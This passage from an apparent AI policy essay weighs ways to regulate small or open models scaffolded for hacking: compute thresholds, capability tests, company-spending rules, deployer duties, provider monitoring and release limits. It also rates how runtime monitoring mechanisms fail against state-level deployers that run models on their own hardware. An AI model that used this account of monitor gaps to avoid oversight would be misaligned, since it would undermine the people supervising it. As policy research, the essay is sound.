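Others who disagree about much else accept a version of this. Ansari calls thresholds a useful pre-screen, "necessary" but "not sufficient". He says Erben and colleagues give the most technically detailed defense of the EU's approach, with a framework for defining, measuring and updating the threshold. They limit that framework to training and describe inference-side enforcement as an open problem. Even the defenders of thresholds therefore claim less for them than critics assume.

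The filter works well for the large models it selects. Ord points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of these models to consider inference compute when they assess risk. For the frontier model in the table, the inference budget doesn't affect whether the law covers the model, but it should affect how the developer tests it.

But a filter also has to be judged by the dangerous models it misses. Selecting a harmless model creates some unnecessary work for the developer, who in the EU can contest the classification. If the filter misses a dangerous model, someone else has to notice the danger. The Commission can then designate the model even though it is below the threshold. The Commission evidently considers more than the weights relevant, since its guidelines advise developers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect their model to use. But the standard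 for designation is still equivalence to the most advanced models, and a scaffolded small model could be dangerous without meeting it.

Ord notes that the AI Act would allow regulators to move towards thresholds based on capability, but California's SB 53 would not. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations stays outside the California and New York laws whatever anyone discovers about it, unless its developer trains it further or legislators change the rule. The defense that a threshold is only a first filter is therefore much stronger in Europe than in those two states.

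Even in Europe, designation may come too late for open models. The Commission or its scientific panel would first need evidence that a small model was dangerous in a good scaffold, and no rule requires the developer of a model below the compute threshold to look for that evidence. By the time an outside researcher found it, people could have downloaded the weights many times, and imposing duties on the developer would not recall those copies.

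## What rules could measure besides training compute

Lawmakers could make duties depend on how a developer trained a model, how the model performs on tests, how much the company spends, or who runs the finished system. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared frontier AI rules and found that they require largely the same things of developers but differ in what they govern.

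Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements from scaffolds and extra inference "non-model gains". They want to keep rules on models but add others, because a developer can't predict before release everything that users will build. (Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies shared its duties.)

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

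Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use long inference. The duties would fall on the model's developer, not on anyone who later put the model in a scaffold.

This rule would cover Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but miss gpt-oss-20b, which took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would also miss Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula and isn't a reasoning model. Goemans and colleagues cite a result in which that model, with a scaffold that repeatedly combined its attempts into better ones, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Repeated attempts don't require a model trained for long reasoning, so the rule would miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

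Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries. Regulators would have to decide how much reasoning training is enough to count, for example when a developer trains a small model on a few thousand answers from a larger one. Since most leading developers now train their models to reason, the rule would also come close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴, which would cover many more developers.

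### Tested capability

Duties could instead begin when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as a set score on a test of how well it builds exploits. This is the most direct way to identify a dangerous small model, as long as the testers use a good scaffold. Goemans and colleagues think testers should ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of a model in a given time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against making a law's coverage depend on such results. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer whose duties begin when it discovers a danger also has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a cautiously written trigger for models that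 clearly show very dangerous capabilities.

A law could remove the bad incentive by requiring the tests regardless of their results. But it would then need another way to decide who has to test, which means going back to compute, spending or a similar measure. The law could also let regulators act on results from outside researchers, although for an open model those may come after release.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that capability thresholds specify what developers must do but mostly leave open who may use a dangerous capability. It proposes using the same tests to decide which users get access to which capabilities. This would work only while someone controls access to the model.

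### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their example, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as institutions, whereas it regulates drugs one product at a time, since a finished drug doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

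Applying a rule to the company avoids having to define a new model. A rule on training may miss a developer that greatly improves an old model with a new scaffold. A company rule could require the developer to report regularly on major new capabilities in all its models and systems. It could also require the developer to report any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, including a decision to put an existing model into a new system.

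The rule would cover a large company's small models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They also doubt that a system running hundreds of small models at once is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

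The bigger problem is that the rule would miss anyone who spends less than $1 billion, and a startup can scaffold an open model for far less. The sample wording also counts only work intended to develop or train models, so spending on scaffolds might not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous systems behind the frontier could escape regulation, and say they have no "very good answer" for them. Strict rules on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

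Goemans and colleagues, who cite this proposal, accept rules on companies as a foundation but would combine them with rules on systems or cloud services. They warn that rules on companies work poorly for open models, may favor established firms and can turn into box-ticking.

The US executive branch is considering another company-based scheme, according to Lawfare. A self-regulatory organization, supervised by a government agency, would write binding rules for all frontier developers. The scheme would have the same gap, because a company that only scaffolds an open model is not a frontier developer.

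### Duties on those who build or deploy systems

Most products built on AI models add little to what the models can do. Goemans and colleagues would therefore put extra duties only on companies whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model, especially in coding, AI research or hacking. Those companies would have to test the whole system and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The rule could cover a company that turned a small open model into a strong hacking system, and that company would know its scaffold better than the model's developer does.

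The trigger is hard to write. A fixed level of ability is a better trigger than how much a scaffold improves a model, because a scaffold can greatly improve a weak model and still leave it harmless, and a simple one can add little to a model that was already dangerous. But that is still a capability trigger, applied to a different company, and regulators would still have to find the few relevant companies among a very large number.

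A badly written rule could burden too many businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. By their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. A rule limited to highly capable hacking systems would avoid most of this burden. According to Ansari, some researchers would still start with voluntary guidance and duties on model developers.

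Deployers could at least keep a record of the models they use. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that American companies widely use Chinese open models, but much of this use is hard to track. The report looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A record would help a regulator find companies that scaffold open models, but not individuals or criminals.

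The author of a free scaffold may have no company and no customers. Goemans and colleagues note that once people know how to build a scaffold, that knowledge spreads freely. A duty on the author would come too late to stop others from using it.

### Monitoring by cloud and API providers

Companies that rent out computers or sell access to models could check who their customers are, what they ask for and how much compute they use. Goemans and colleagues think these checks would work best together. If software flagged a possibly dangerous request and the customer's compute use also jumped, the provider could inspect selected logs, unless it had already verified that the customer had a legitimate purpose.

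Ansari surveyed twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it runs. Six monitor use, seven verify information about it and seven restrict it. Ansari rated each from the research literature and from documentation published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, choosing the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | a major provider already sells the basic technology | 15 |
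| Near-term | the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires research | important parts are missing, five to ten years away | 2 |
| Speculative | only an academic idea | 1 |

A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if it has a commercial basis, whether or not it would work as a safeguard. Counting tokens for billing qualifies, and so does publishing a model's test results, even though nobody outside the company can verify them.

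A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Both are among the fifteen, so using the second rater's judgment would reduce the total to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with small disagreements penalized lightly and 0.53 with every disagreement counted in full. Neither figure is precise, because only seven mechanisms were rated twice.

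Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would work against uncooperative users and against deployers, the companies or governments that run the model. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated as adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (a state, for example) | 3 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, 17 mechanisms were rated inadequate and three partly effective: limits on the rate of requests, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and protected hardware that can prove which model is running. Most of the 17 fail because a state can run the model on its own computers, where no outside provider can apply them. A second rater checked only the readiness ratings, so these adversary ratings are one person's judgment.

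The ratings are less useful for judging scaffolds because Ansari puts people who build scaffolds in the same category as people who retrain models, but explains the category's results by what retraining can do. Someone who builds a scaffold without changing the model's weights may be easier or harder to stop than someone who retrains the model.

Dangerous uses of small models are also hard for compute providers to notice. On rented hardware, a job like AISLE's cheap search of the FreeBSD kernel would look like ordinary work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous uses will always take enough compute to stand out, and Ansari expects the compute required to shrink as models become more efficient.

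Some providers already monitor their strongest models more closely. Google's cloud platform, for instance, keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain models, including Claude Mythos. A small model in a strong scaffold wouldn't get this extra monitoring if providers chose what to monitor based only on the model.

Reading more customers' requests would solve part of that problem but would seriously intrude on their privacy. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications and says it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring to be effective.

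### Open weights on private hardware

Someone can run a small open model on their own computer without using a provider. Qwen3-8B, for example, can run on one graphics card. Ansari's fallback is to regulate the chips, but controls on data-center chips wouldn't affect a card someone already has at home.

Ord argues that if capability depends more on inference, the weights of open models become less useful and less dangerous, because users have to pay for the inference themselves. But an attacker with only a few targets can still afford it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

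Those two models are large, but their results show how quickly open models are improving. In July 2026, AISI found that the two performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their ability.

#### Restricting release

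A government could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or it could delay or forbid publication. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favors a path between fully open and fully closed models, partly because users can bypass the safeguards built into open ones. A Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

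Some developers already limit access voluntarily. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models. A delay gives defenders a short head start, while a registration requirement can last as long as the company keeps the weights private.

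National rules have limited reach. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which argues that the United States should develop safer ones. Just Security warns that shutting down American work on open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A coordinated policy is still possible, though. By July, the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to rein in open models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

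Industry groups oppose broad restrictions. In December, the Business Software Alliance urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Release rules also come too late for small models that people have already downloaded, such as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Such rules can only limit how good the next generation of open models is.

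#### Strengthening defences

Better defences can work no matter which model an attacker uses. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, governments should invest massively in protecting critical infrastructure, including by giving defenders frontier models. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

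Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Cisco has also released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. People also can't patch the human body against a new disease the way they patch software.

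#### The debate in autumn 2026

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become an open model in April. By his account, GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had changed. He expected more security incidents, but not a sudden jump in risk.

Within weeks, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

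A quiet first month is weak evidence of safety, because attackers may need months to turn a new model into working operations. A surge in disclosures is also inconclusive, because it doesn't show which models people used, and each disclosure gives defenders a chance to fix a flaw. Lambert cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. That is a serious ability for an open model, although an attacker would still have to get victims to the site.

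The debate is also more about open models in general than about small ones. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of the model that Z.ai also released openly, has 320 billion parameters, so it is much harder to run at home than the small models in most of the scaffolding experiments.

### What restricting a frontier model achieves

Governments and companies now restrict some frontier models, even though cheaper systems can do part of the same work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published its framework by October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

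R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If an open model can do the same job, restrictions mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Attackers can switch to the open model, where nobody monitors them, while defenders without special access lose a useful tool.

But a system that does one step of a job well may still rarely finish the job. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then building an exploit for it. A cheap system finds a suitable flaw 80% of the time but can exploit it only 2% of the time, so it completes 1.6% of attacks. A frontier model succeeds at the two steps 90% and 70% of the time, so it completes 63%. Restricting the frontier model would therefore prevent most of the successful attacks, even though the cheap system is nearly as good at finding flaws.

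These made-up numbers fit the evidence on Mythos, which had a clearer lead in building exploits than in finding flaws. They also show why restrictions may hurt defenders less than attackers, since defenders only need to find flaws, which the cheap system does almost as well.

However, an attacker could use the cheap system to find the flaw and the frontier model only for the exploit. That combination would complete 56% of attacks. A restriction therefore has to cover the step that cheaper systems can't do, even if the customer needs the frontier model only briefly.

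Even a temporary restriction can be useful. If open models reach the same level four to seven months later, defenders have that long to repair what the restricted model finds. The benefit depends on how many defenders get access and how quickly they act, and it ends once cheaper systems can also do the hard step. A restriction should therefore come with a plan for testing those systems and for lifting the restriction when it no longer helps.

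Goemans and colleagues add that risk depends on how many people can do harm as well as on the ability of the best model. Restricting a frontier model can limit what the most capable attackers achieve, but it doesn't stop better scaffolds from helping more people do harm with models they already have.

### How the proposals treat three cases

| Proposal | Frontier developer | Company scaffolding an open model | Lone user with private hardware |
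|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold for reasoning models | covered, as it usually is already | no duty for the scaffold; the model's developer may have one | no duty |
| Tested capability | covered if a model reaches the level | covered only if the law applies to systems as well as models | no practical way to enforce a duty |
| Company spending | covered, including its small models and scaffolds | exempt if it spends less than the limit | exempt |
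| Duties on system builders and deployers | covered for its own products | covered if the system is capable enough | very hard to find |
| Cloud and API monitoring | can monitor its own customers | visible only when it uses a provider | invisible |
| Restrictions on releasing weights | limits what it can publish | may lose access to future models but keeps existing ones | same as for the company |
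| Stronger defences | can supply tools and early access to defenders | can help find and repair flaws | attacks become harder, whichever model the user has |
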